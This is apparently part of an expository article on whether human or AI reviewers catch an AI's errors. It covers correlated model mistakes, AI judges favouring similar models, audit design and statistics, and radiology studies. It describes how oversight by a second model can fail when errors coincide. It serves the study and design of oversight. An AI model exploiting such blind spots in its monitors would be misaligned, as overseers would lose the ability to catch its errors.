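If progress leaves the same difficult cases for every model, better models should make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they do. Their measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would if they were equally accurate but independent:

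CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and because each question has four wrong options, they would choose the same wrong one on about 1%. Their expected agreement is therefore 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, that is 14 points above the expected level, out of a possible 35, so CAPA is 0.4. A score of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. When a model gives a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities, not just the top choice.

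The researchers took 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped them by accuracy, and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend, unlike in the two-class example, where only hard questions are left to get wrong. They haven't established what causes the trend, which was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

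The similarity affects how well one model can check another. When nine models marked the answers of 39 others, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from another company's model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against a key, the smaller model had scored 41% and the other company's model 51%. In training, a strong model that learned from a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

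Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In their sample of 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would raise that figure even for models with nothing else in common. The 349 models came from the same leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

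Both studies compare models only with other models. They give good reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's errors, but they provide little evidence about whether a person will. Models could be converging on mistakes that people also make or on ones that no person would make. To tell which, researchers need people's answers to the same questions, and a later section covers the studies that have them.

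### Failures on tasks that people find easy

The main counterargument is that AI also fails at things people can do easily, and almost any person would be a good check on those errors. The best-known recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

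Those two figures are less comparable than they look. Ten members of the public tried each game, and "people can solve it" means at least two finished it. The models' score depends on how many actions they took compared with a strong human player, so it isn't the share of games they solved. The formula squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as that player on a level gets 25% for it.

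The way the models were tested also caused some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, which credits the model with solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the software that connected the model to the games, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

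Newer models have closed much of the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning between steps. These scores made the difference between people and AI on this benchmark look much less lasting than it had in March.

This could meet the condition in the two-class example, since models improved very quickly on puzzles that people can solve. But the condition also requires slower progress on tasks that people find hard, and ARC-AGI-3 has no such tasks to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in mathematics suggest that progress on hard tasks hasn't been slow. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, reports findings that difficulty for people doesn't correlate with difficulty for AI. If that were also true of ordinary work, a reviewer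 would do no worse on the tasks the AI gets wrong than on other tasks.

The puzzles can show that some tasks are easy for people and hard for a given model, but not how common those tasks are in a hospital or an office, because the designers chose them for that difference. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the designers reworked any game that fewer than two people could finish.

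A high score doesn't prove that such failures have disappeared, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. The creator of the games thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the results can't show what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on. Failures that a person would easily spot may therefore last longest on tasks where no popular benchmark has drawn developers' attention.

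Even a small number of AI errors on cases that are easy for people would change how much a human check adds. Suppose the improved AI in the two-class example also fails on 300 such cases, and the reviewer misses the usual 5% of those errors. The AI now makes about 710 errors, and the reviewer catches 64% of them instead of 41%. A designer has to look at the errors the AI makes on the organisation's own cases to know whether the number of easy-case errors is closer to 300 or to 3.

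## How to measure whether people and an AI fail on the same cases

Measuring how often reviewers would miss an AI's errors requires recording the people's answers, the AI's answers and the correct answers for the same cases. Amoei and colleagues describe how a hospital could do this in a *paired audit* before adopting a language model. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases, so the audit of 1,000 patients in the first section is imaginary. The same procedure would work for loan applications or content moderation.

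### Running the audit

1. Take a sample of the cases the AI would handle in practice, and decide in advance what will settle the right answers.
2. Have people judge every case without seeing the AI's answer, and record their judgements.
3. Run one fixed version of the AI on the same information.
4. Score both sets of answers against the reference standard.
5. Count the cases that both got right, that only the person got wrong, that only the AI got wrong, and that both got wrong.
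6. Fill in a separate four-cell table for each type of case.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) recommend giving each person the cases in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order, they may all be tired by the last cases, which would make those cases look harder than they are.

The AI's version has to stay fixed because an update can change which cases it gets wrong, even if its accuracy stays the same. If clinicians examine the patient while the model reads a short summary, the clinicians and the model may make different errors only because they had different information. A reviewer who has more information in practice than in the audit may therefore do better than the audit suggests.

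An invented breakdown of the same 1,000 patients shows why the last step matters. The forecast here is the number of errors we would expect clinicians and the model to share if they failed independently.

| Type of case | Cases | Clinician errors | Model errors | Shared errors | Forecast | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 200 | 50 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 30% |
| Ordinary | 800 | 45 | 35 | 3 | 2 | 9% |
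| All | 1,000 | 95 | 75 | 15 | 7 | 20% |

The clinicians miss 30% of the model's errors on atypical cases but only 9% on ordinary ones, a difference that isn't visible in the overall figure of 20%. Forecasting the two types separately gives a total of 12 shared errors, compared with 7 when all the cases are forecast together. So about five of the eight shared errors above the overall forecast are explained by atypical cases being harder for both the clinicians and the model. The other three could come from chance or from differences in difficulty within each type.

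All of this describes people working without AI. Amoei and colleagues propose repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, since seeing its answers may change their judgement.

### Putting a number on the overlap

The first section introduced the shared-error rate, 1.5% in this audit, and the conditional miss rate, 20%. A third measure is the ratio of the shared-error rate to its forecast under independence:

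ratio = shared-error rate ÷ (AI's error rate × people's error rate)

The clinicians were wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so the forecast is 0.71% and the ratio is 2.1. Dividing the conditional miss rate (20%) by the clinicians' overall error rate (9.5%) also gives 2.1.

Researchers often use measures on which 0 means independence and 1 is the maximum. Two of these start from the same difference:

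D = (both right × both wrong) − (only AI wrong × only person wrong) = 845 × 15 − 60 × 80 = 7,875

The *phi correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to right and wrong answers. It divides D by the square root of the product of four totals, which are how often each judge was right and how often each was wrong:

phi = 7,875 ÷ √(925 × 75 × 905 × 95) ≈ 0.10

*Yule's Q* divides D by the sum of the same two products:

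Q = 7,875 ÷ (845 × 15 + 60 × 80) ≈ 0.45

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, note that phi and Q always have the same sign and that phi is never further from zero than Q. So two studies with identical counts can report the same overlap as a phi of 0.10 and a Q of 0.45.

*Error consistency* is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer was right. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it to compare people with image-recognition systems. It uses the same formula as the CAPA measure in the previous section, except that agreement here means both are right or both are wrong.

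The clinicians and the model agree in this sense on 86% of cases, and independent judges with the same accuracy would agree on 84.4%. Error consistency is therefore (0.86 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.10. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains this number in terms of copying. Two equally accurate judges would have an error consistency of 0.10 if one copied the other's result on 10% of cases and judged the rest independently.

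Unlike error consistency, CAPA distinguishes between identical wrong answers and different ones, so calculating it requires the diagnoses themselves as well as the four counts. For open-ended questions, Goel and colleagues assume that independent judges never give the same wrong answer by chance, so expected agreement is the chance that both are right, here 83.7%. CAPA would be 0.14 if the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis in all 15 cases they both got wrong, and 0.05 if they always gave different ones.

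### Why a low correlation can hide a useless check

The clinicians in the audit missed more than twice as many of the model's errors as independence predicts, yet phi and kappa were only 0.10, which can look like almost no relationship. Both measures become much more misleading when AI errors are rare.

Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of cases and people err on 10%, including every case the AI gets wrong. In 100,000 cases, both would err on 100, people alone on 9,900 and the AI alone on none, so a review by these people would catch none of the AI's errors. The table compares this example with the hospital audit and with a version in which the error rates are swapped.

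| | Hospital audit | AI errors rare | Human errors rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 7.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| People's error rate | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Shared-error rate | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ratio to forecast | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Phi | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Yule's Q | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional miss rate | 20% | 100% | 1% |

Phi is about the same in all three columns, although review catches 80% of the AI's errors in the first, none in the second and 99% in the third. Of the measures, only the conditional miss rate differs between the last two columns, because it is the only one that depends on who is checking whom.

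Phi combines two differences, and only the first matters for review. Where AI errors are rare, people fail on 100% of the cases the AI gets wrong and about 10% of the cases it gets right, a difference of 90 percentage points. The AI fails on 1% of the cases people get wrong and none of the cases they get right, a difference of one point. Phi is the square root of the product of these differences, √(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095. It is low because the second difference is small, as it always is when the AI rarely errs. With these error rates, phi cannot exceed 0.095 and kappa cannot exceed 0.018.

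A phi that looks moderate can go with a large difference in miss rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares two programs by the same developer that detect AI-written text. On one set of test texts, the phi between their misses was 0.43. One program missed 36% of the texts the other missed and 4% of those the other caught. Phi was 0.45 among texts of similar length, so length didn't explain the overlap.

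Kappa can be very low even when two raters agree on nearly everything, a problem medical statisticians call a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes an example with high agreement and a negative kappa. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox arises when one outcome is very common, as correct answers are with an accurate AI.

One possible remedy is to divide phi or kappa by the highest value it could have with the same error rates. Both are then 0.12 for the hospital audit and 1 where AI errors are rare. But they are also 1 where human errors are rare and the review works almost perfectly, so this doesn't solve the problem of direction.

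Yule's Q has the opposite fault. It equals 1 whenever one judge's errors all fall among the other's, even if the AI made only three errors in the whole audit. The ratio to the forecast can also be very large on little evidence. If people and the AI each err on 0.1% of cases, the forecast for 10,000 cases is 0.01 shared errors, so a single shared error gives a ratio of 100. The same problem arises in research on which diseases occur together, where *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* warns that the ratio can be unduly large for rare diseases. The ratio also has an upper limit. If people fail on half of all cases, it can't exceed 2.

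Many other measures exist. In *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021) simulated data with different base rates and found that some measures behaved alike at some rates but not at others. They also describe a family of measures, popular in ecology, that leave out cases where neither event occurs, because two sites that both lack a rare species may have little else in common. The conditional miss rate also ignores cases that both judges got right, which would otherwise outweigh the few that matter.

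The conditional miss rate is the most useful single number for judging a check, but a rate of 20% could mean either that reviewers are usually good and struggle with the AI's errors, or that they fail on 20% of all cases. A checker with different skills would help in the first situation, while in the second the reviewers may just need to be better. An audit should also give people's error rate on the cases the AI got right, which is 8.6% in the hospital example. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can calculate everything except CAPA from them.

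### How many cases an audit needs

The conditional miss rate depends only on cases the AI got wrong, so the number of AI errors in the sample limits its precision. A standard formula gives the number needed for a 95% confidence interval of a chosen width:

AI errors needed = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

Here *p* is the expected miss rate and *e* is the margin of error. For a miss rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 96 errors. An AI that errs on 7.5% of cases makes that many errors in about 1,280 cases, while one that errs on 0.1% takes about 96,000. Halving the margin to 5 points raises the second figure to about 384,000.

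A 1,000-case audit of the second AI would contain one AI error on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Even if it contained three errors and the reviewers missed them all, the true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 100%.

Establishing independence takes many cases, even when AI errors are fairly common. In the hospital audit, the 95% confidence interval for the shared-error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, or about 1.3 to 3.5 times the forecast, which is enough to reject independence. But Amoei and colleagues also examined how often a pair whose errors really are independent would pass a test that requires shared errors to stay below 1.2 times the forecast. Such a pair passes in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of those with 20,000.

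The 3% is low because an independent pair should produce about seven shared errors in 1,000 cases, but the whole confidence interval lies below the limit only if the audit finds two or fewer. Most of the other audits would be inconclusive, and Amoei and colleagues say the hospital should then judge more cases or use the model more narrowly. They describe 1,000 cases as a minimum for detecting serious harms that occur in about 1% of cases, not as enough to estimate their rate precisely.

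Error consistency is also noisy, and for years researchers often published it without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate them by *bootstrapping*. For an audit of 1,000 cases, a computer draws 1,000 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates error consistency. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, roughly the size of the difference a well-known study had found between people and machines.

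They then re-examined that study, which compared 52 image-recognition models with people. Its main conclusion still held, since people's errors were more like each other's than like the models'. But many of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

Near-perfect accuracy causes another problem, because error consistency is zero whenever one judge makes no errors. In the earlier example with rare AI errors, people fail on every case the AI gets wrong. Yet more than a third of 1,000-case samples would contain no AI errors and would give a value of zero, the same as if the errors were independent. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. This is sensible in a laboratory, where researchers can make images harder until people start to fail, but a hospital that kept only its harder cases would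 be measuring the overlap on a different mix of cases than it normally handles.

When reliable outcomes already exist, an organisation can save a lot of human effort by having people review only a selected set of cases. It could run the AI on 96,000 old cases, find its 96 or so errors, and mix them with several hundred cases the AI got right. Reviewers would then judge these cases without knowing which ones the AI got wrong. The main drawback is that they may be more careful with an unusually difficult batch than in their ordinary work. Their overall error rate on the batch is also a poor estimate of their usual one unless someone adjusts for the mix.

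### Shared errors that escape the count

If investigators determine the right answer only where the person and the AI disagree, they will miss every case where both gave the same wrong answer. This shortcut saves effort, because determining the right answer often takes more work than getting either judgement. In the hospital audit, it would mean investigating 140 cases instead of 1,000. But if the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis in the 15 shared errors, all 15 would count as correct, and the measured conditional miss rate would be zero.

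Laboratory medicine has long called this shortcut *discrepancy analysis*. Researchers run a new test and an imperfect older one on the same samples, then use a third test to settle the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference standard, says that experts typically advise against it because the estimates are biased. Since researchers retest only the disagreements, retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not an agreement into a disagreement.

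Some studies still check only disagreements. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 results on which a new test for brain infections differed from existing tests. More than half remained unresolved, but the new test's agreement with the existing tests on positive samples still rose to 95.3%. A study of AI for detecting brain haemorrhages, discussed in the next section, also checked only disagreements.

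The solution is to check a random sample of agreements as well, and scale up the number of errors found there to estimate the total. The hospital audit has 860 agreements, so a sample of 200 would contain three or four of the 15 shared errors on average. This is much less practical when the AI is very accurate. In the example with 100 shared errors in 100,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 agreements would contain about one on average, and about a third of samples that size would contain none.

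An audit can also miss shared errors when its answer key is human opinion. Suppose a panel of senior clinicians provides the reference standard for the hospital audit and repeats 10 of the 15 errors that the clinician and the model share. The audit then shows 5 shared errors, 85 clinician errors and 65 model errors. The forecast for those totals is 5.5 shared errors, so the clinician's and the model's errors now look independent. The panel would also mark the model wrong whenever the model was right and the panel shared the clinician's mistake.

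*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) addresses the same difficulty. It compared AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects and measured how many of the human reviewers' points the AI also raised. The paper notes that when the reviews differ, the AI or the human reviewer may be wrong, or the AI may have noticed something that people missed. The researchers therefore looked separately at major problems that only the AI had raised.

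Random mistakes in an answer key have the opposite effect and make the overlap look too large. For example, an AI might get 100 of 100,000 yes/no cases wrong, while people fail independently on 10% of cases and so miss 10 of the 100. If the key is wrong on 500 cases at random, the AI's correct answers on nearly all of those would be scored as wrong, along with about 450 of the people's answers. The audit would show about 600 AI errors and a conditional miss rate of 77% instead of 10%.

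So the answer key has to be much more accurate than the AI, which gets harder as the AI improves. When an audit of a very accurate system finds that people also fail on most of the cases it gets wrong, those cases are worth checking by hand first, because many of them may be mistakes in the key.

### Choosing a reference standard

A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer when radiologists disagree about a scan, but a pathologist still has to read it. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* reports 26 discrepant cases among 38,824 specimens from two English hospital departments. That rate is very low, but it includes only discrepancies that came to light. More than half of the errors were made in reading slides under the microscope, mostly for diagnoses that are very difficult or that pathologists often disagree on. Another six came from inadequate sampling.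 The errors that remain when biopsy is the reference standard may therefore fall on hard cases too.

The greater weakness is that doctors order biopsies only for patients with suspicious findings. If the radiologist and the AI both consider a scan harmless, the patient probably won't have a biopsy, and a cancer they both missed won't be counted. Checking only disagreements would leave out the same shared misses, but it would also leave out shared false alarms, which biopsies do catch.

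Follow-up can reveal some of those missed cancers, because it includes patients whom everyone sent home. A tumour that appears within a year or two suggests that the original reading was wrong but doesn't prove it, since the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time. A slow-growing tumour may not appear within that period. Follow-up can also lose patients who move away or change hospitals. By the time the results arrive, the developers may have replaced the AI, so the audit would describe a version nobody uses.

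Outside medicine, the closest equivalent is to wait for the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a machine part breaks. This avoids relying on an expert's opinion, but the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can't detect cases where the loan officer and the AI both wrongly refused someone. An engineer who replaces a suspect part may likewise never find out whether it would have failed. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a sensible loan can still go bad if the borrower falls ill.

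Planting errors avoids the wait and most doubts about the right answer, since whoever planted them knows where they are. The designer can also plant as many as needed, which helps when real errors are too rare to study. *To Err Is Human* (2025) inserted 90 mistakes into scientific papers to see how many an AI checker would find. Other researchers have tested people in the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors.

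Designers plant the errors they can think of, and these may be much easier or harder to find than the AI's own. In the first section's invented example, reviewers missed 10% of planted errors and 60% of real ones. That difference is informative, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI that writes and tests software, proposes measuring it with a *coincident-failure ratio*. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. In the invented example, it is 6.

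When reviewers see the AI's output, Ghanem's version is more suitable than the earlier ratio. A correct output contains no error to miss, and reviewers can only go wrong by changing it, so planted errors make a fairer comparison than cases the AI got right. Ghanem's version still requires a sample of the AI's real errors, so planted errors can't replace the audit. Designers can make planted errors more realistic by reusing the AI's past mistakes. But if they collect these from complaints and corrections, they will have only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and the reviewers will probably look better than they are.

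## What has been measured among clinicians

Studies that compare clinicians with AI usually report how accurate each was, and many also report how many of the clinicians' misses the AI found. Few report how many of the AI's misses the clinicians found, which is what a human check depends on, but several publish enough counts to calculate it. Most of those counts cover only patients who had the disease, so they can show how often clinicians and AI missed the same findings, but not how often they raised the same false alarms.

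### Brain haemorrhages on CT scans

The study closest to a paired audit comes from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three programs that look for bleeding in the brain on 3,902 head scans from late 2022. The hospital used none of them at the time, so its radiologists had worked without AI. An on-call radiologist, typically a trainee, had read each scan first, and a fully qualified one had read it again within a few days. The hospital now plans to adopt the best of the three, so the study is very nearly the check before adoption that Amoei and colleagues propose, though it tested image software rather than a language model.

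A specialist reviewed the 385 scans that either radiologist or any program had flagged, and passed doubtful ones to a neuroradiologist. The review found a haemorrhage in 176 of them. The first radiologist had missed 24 of the 176 and the second had missed 8. The best program, Aidoc, missed 17. The other two programs, whose makers asked for anonymity, missed 68 and 64.

The paper also gives the number of haemorrhages that each radiologist and program would have missed together, and the rest follows by subtraction.

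| Pair | Radiologist missed | Program missed | Both missed | Expected if independent | Radiologist's misses that the program caught | Program's misses that the radiologist caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader and Aidoc | 24 | 17 | 7 | 2.3 | 71% | 59% |
| Second reader and Aidoc | 8 | 17 | 2 | 0.8 | 75% | 88% |
| First reader and program B | 24 | 64 | 21 | 8.7 | 13% | 67% |
| Second reader and program B | 8 | 64 | 5 | 2.9 | 38% | 92% |

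(Program A is missing because the paper gives two different counts, 3 and 6, of the first reader's misses that it caught.)

Aidoc and the radiologists each caught most of the haemorrhages that the other missed, which fits Järlevi and colleagues' conclusion that people and AI often make errors that don't overlap. But shared misses were about two to three times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. The first reader missed 14% of all haemorrhages and 41% of those that Aidoc missed. Aidoc missed only 17, so the 41% could plausibly be anything from 22% to 64%, but even 22% is well above 14%.

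The haemorrhages that radiologists missed were mainly very small, shallow bleeds over the upper surface of the brain. A program might well find those hard to detect too.

Aidoc would still have been a valuable second check on the first reader. It caught 17 of the first reader's 24 misses, one more than the second reader. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first reader and Aidoc together would have found 96% of haemorrhages, about the same as the second reader's 95.5%. They call the 96% an upper bound because it assumes the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. Aidoc raised 39 false alarms, nearly twice as many as the first reader.

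### Catching in two directions

Program B caught 3 of the first reader's 24 misses, so it looks almost useless as a check on that reader. But the first reader caught 43 of program B's 64 misses. Both results come from the same 21 shared misses. Dividing by the radiologist's 24 misses shows how well the program checks the radiologist, and dividing by the program's 64 shows how well the radiologist checks the program. To get from one to the other:

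share of AI misses that people catch = 1 − (1 − share of people's misses that the AI catches) × people's misses ÷ AI misses

For the first reader and program B, that is 1 − (1 − 0.125) × 24 ÷ 64, or 67%.

Papers tend to emphasise how many human misses the AI caught, probably because most of them are about AI as an aid to clinicians. Someone designing human oversight needs to know how many of the AI's misses clinicians would catch, and can't work that out from the reported figure without also knowing how often clinicians and the AI each miss. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of cancers and an AI catches 80% of those, so that both miss 2% of all cancers. If the AI also misses 10% overall, clinicians catch 80% of its misses. If the AI misses only 2% overall, clinicians miss all of those cancers too, so they catch none of its misses.

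In Stockholm, both radiologists caught a smaller share of Aidoc's misses than of program B's (59% against 67%, and 88% against 92%). We would expect this if a better program leaves harder errors behind, as in the two-class example earlier, but the differences are small and could easily be chance.

### Haemorrhages that nobody reported

The Stockholm researchers treated the other 3,517 scans as healthy because both radiologists and all three programs had called them negative, and nobody looked at those images again. A haemorrhage that all five readers missed would therefore have counted as a healthy scan. The paper reports that the programs found eight haemorrhages that both radiologists had missed, but the researchers had no way to detect any that the programs missed too.

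Some of the shared misses in the table are known only because another reader or program caught them. The second reader or one of the other programs found the seven haemorrhages that the first reader and Aidoc both missed. With fewer readers, the measured overlap would have been smaller.

Järlevi and colleagues accept that everyone may have missed some subtle haemorrhages, but they consider the risk of missing an important one minimal after two human readings. Even a few such cases would change the conditional miss rate, because Aidoc has so few known misses. If 5 of the 3,517 scans contained a haemorrhage that everyone missed, the second reader would have missed 7 of Aidoc's 22 misses (32%) instead of 2 of 17 (12%).

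A Moscow study with about six times as many haemorrhages did include scans that nobody had flagged. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) had two experts review 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed a haemorrhage. Radiologists had missed 12 haemorrhages and the AI had missed 45, and none was missed by both. The researchers describe this as complete complementarity.

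The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. If the misses were independent, we would expect about half a shared miss on average, and about 60% of the time there would be none. The experts could see what the radiologist and the AI had concluded, which may have made them less likely to question a scan that both had called clear. The researchers left out scans the experts couldn't agree on, and those may be exactly the scans on which people and AI fail together. The radiologists could also see the AI's results, so the study doesn't show what they would have missed alone.

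### Lung cancers on chest X-rays

An older study of chest X-rays shows how much the overlap depends on what counts as a miss. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) used X-rays from an American screening trial of heavy smokers that began in 2002. They ran a commercial program designed to find nodules (small round spots in the lung) and compared its results with the readings the trial's radiologists had made long before the AI existed.

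They counted three sets of findings. The first was the nodules that two radiologists found when they looked again with each patient's later X-rays and cancer diagnosis. (One of the two worked for the company that makes the program.) The second was every lung cancer diagnosed within about a year, whether or not it showed on the X-ray. The third was the cancers that the two radiologists could see as nodules.

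| Finding | Total | Both found | Only AI found | Only radiologist found | Both missed | AI misses that radiologists also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 65 | 49 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| All lung cancers | 48 | 33 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Cancers visible as nodules | 34 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The radiologists missed 15% of all the lung cancers but a third of those the AI missed. Both missed the same four cancers, when fewer than two shared misses would be expected if they failed independently. For nodules, the number of shared misses was close to what independence would give, with 1.1 expected and one observed.

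All four shared misses were among the 14 cancers that didn't appear as nodules. In 11 of those 14, the two radiologists who reviewed the X-rays could see no sign of cancer even though they knew the diagnosis. It would be harsh to blame the program or the original radiologist for missing a cancer that doesn't show on the X-ray. A second look at the same X-ray probably wouldn't have helped the patient, though a different kind of test might have. The nodule count is therefore a reasonable measure of how well someone reads X-rays, but the cancer count is a better measure of how well the check protects patients.

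These numbers are far too small to give a precise rate. They also leave out false alarms. The program flagged about 17% of people who didn't have cancer, twice the radiologists' rate.

### Breast cancers that two readers overlooked

Many breast screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram, so the cancers that neither detects are a natural test of whether AI finds the same things difficult. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from the Australian programme, all in women whose mammograms two radiologists had called normal at an earlier screening. Experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms, knowing where the cancer was, and sorted the cases into three groups.

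They judged that 188 cancers had been visible and that the original readers should have acted on them. In another 155 cases, the earlier films showed signs too slight to act on, and in the remaining 386 the reviewers could see nothing. (The paper gives the share of missed cancers as 24.82%, but its own counts give 188 of 729, or 25.8%.)

The researchers retrained two existing AI models, GMIC and GLAM, on images from the same programme and tested each on cases held back from its training. Of the 188 cancers that two radiologists had overlooked, GMIC found 156 (83.0%) and GLAM found 150 (79.8%). Of the other 541 cancers, GMIC found 89.5% and GLAM found 87.3%. Each model was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer that the radiologists had overlooked as it was to miss one of the others.

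The models also did worse when radiologists disagreed about where a cancer was. Two of the radiologists who reviewed the earlier films had also separately drawn boxes around each cancer. GMIC found 95.5% of the cancers whose boxes matched almost perfectly and 90.8% of those whose boxes matched poorly. GLAM found 93.2% and 87.5%.

At face value, the benefit is very large despite the shared difficulty. Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding GMIC to two human readers could find more than 82% of the cancers that would otherwise be overlooked. Some cases can evidently be harder for both the first reader and the check, for the same reasons, even when the check catches most of the first reader's errors.

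But the benefit may not be real, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the models read the earlier films or the later ones. GMIC found 344 (89%) of the 386 cancers that experts couldn't see on the earlier films even when they knew the answer. It is unlikely to have done so from those films, so the models probably read the later ones, on which the programme's radiologists also found the cancers. If so, the study shows that cancers overlooked at one screening are still somewhat harder for AI to find at the next, but not how many the AI would have caught at the earlier screening.

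Before retraining, GMIC found only about 69% of the missed cancers, so a hospital that used the model as supplied might have had a much weaker check.

Two smaller studies looked more closely at the kinds of cancer that AI and radiologists each miss. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, chose 26 cancers on which a commercial AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed in earlier studies. The AI had missed 15 of them, and at least one radiologist had missed the other 11. Fourteen radiologists then described what they could see in each image.

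The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the radiologists missed. The fourteen radiologists rated the cancer very visible in 26% of their assessments of the human misses and 17% of their assessments of the AI's misses. A 2 cm tumour that is obvious afterwards seems more like a lapse of attention than a hard case, and almost any second check can catch a lapse. The AI's misses seem more like cases that a person would also find hard, although at least one radiologist had spotted each of them.

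Van Winkel and colleagues selected only cases where people and AI disagreed, so their study can't show how often both miss the same cancer. They also counted a cancer as a human miss even if only one of the radiologists overlooked it.

*Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) did include cases that both clinicians and AI could get wrong. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. In this pilot study, 35 radiologists, breast physicians and trainees read 30 mammograms, ten of which showed cancer. A version of the AI model GMIC read the same mammograms. The AI got seven cases wrong, and most of the human readers got six wrong, but only one case was in both groups.

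Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI have different strengths. But two unrelated lists of these lengths would share 1.4 cases on average (7 × 6 ÷ 30). The one shared case fits well with independence, but with so few cases it is also consistent with substantial overlap. The AI missed only two cancers. Most readers also missed one of them, and 37% were wrong about the other, so a single reader would still have been an unreliable check on that case.

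The lists are tentative. The researchers set the AI's threshold for calling a case suspicious at the score that worked best on these 30 mammograms, and another threshold would have produced different errors.

### Diagnosis from written cases

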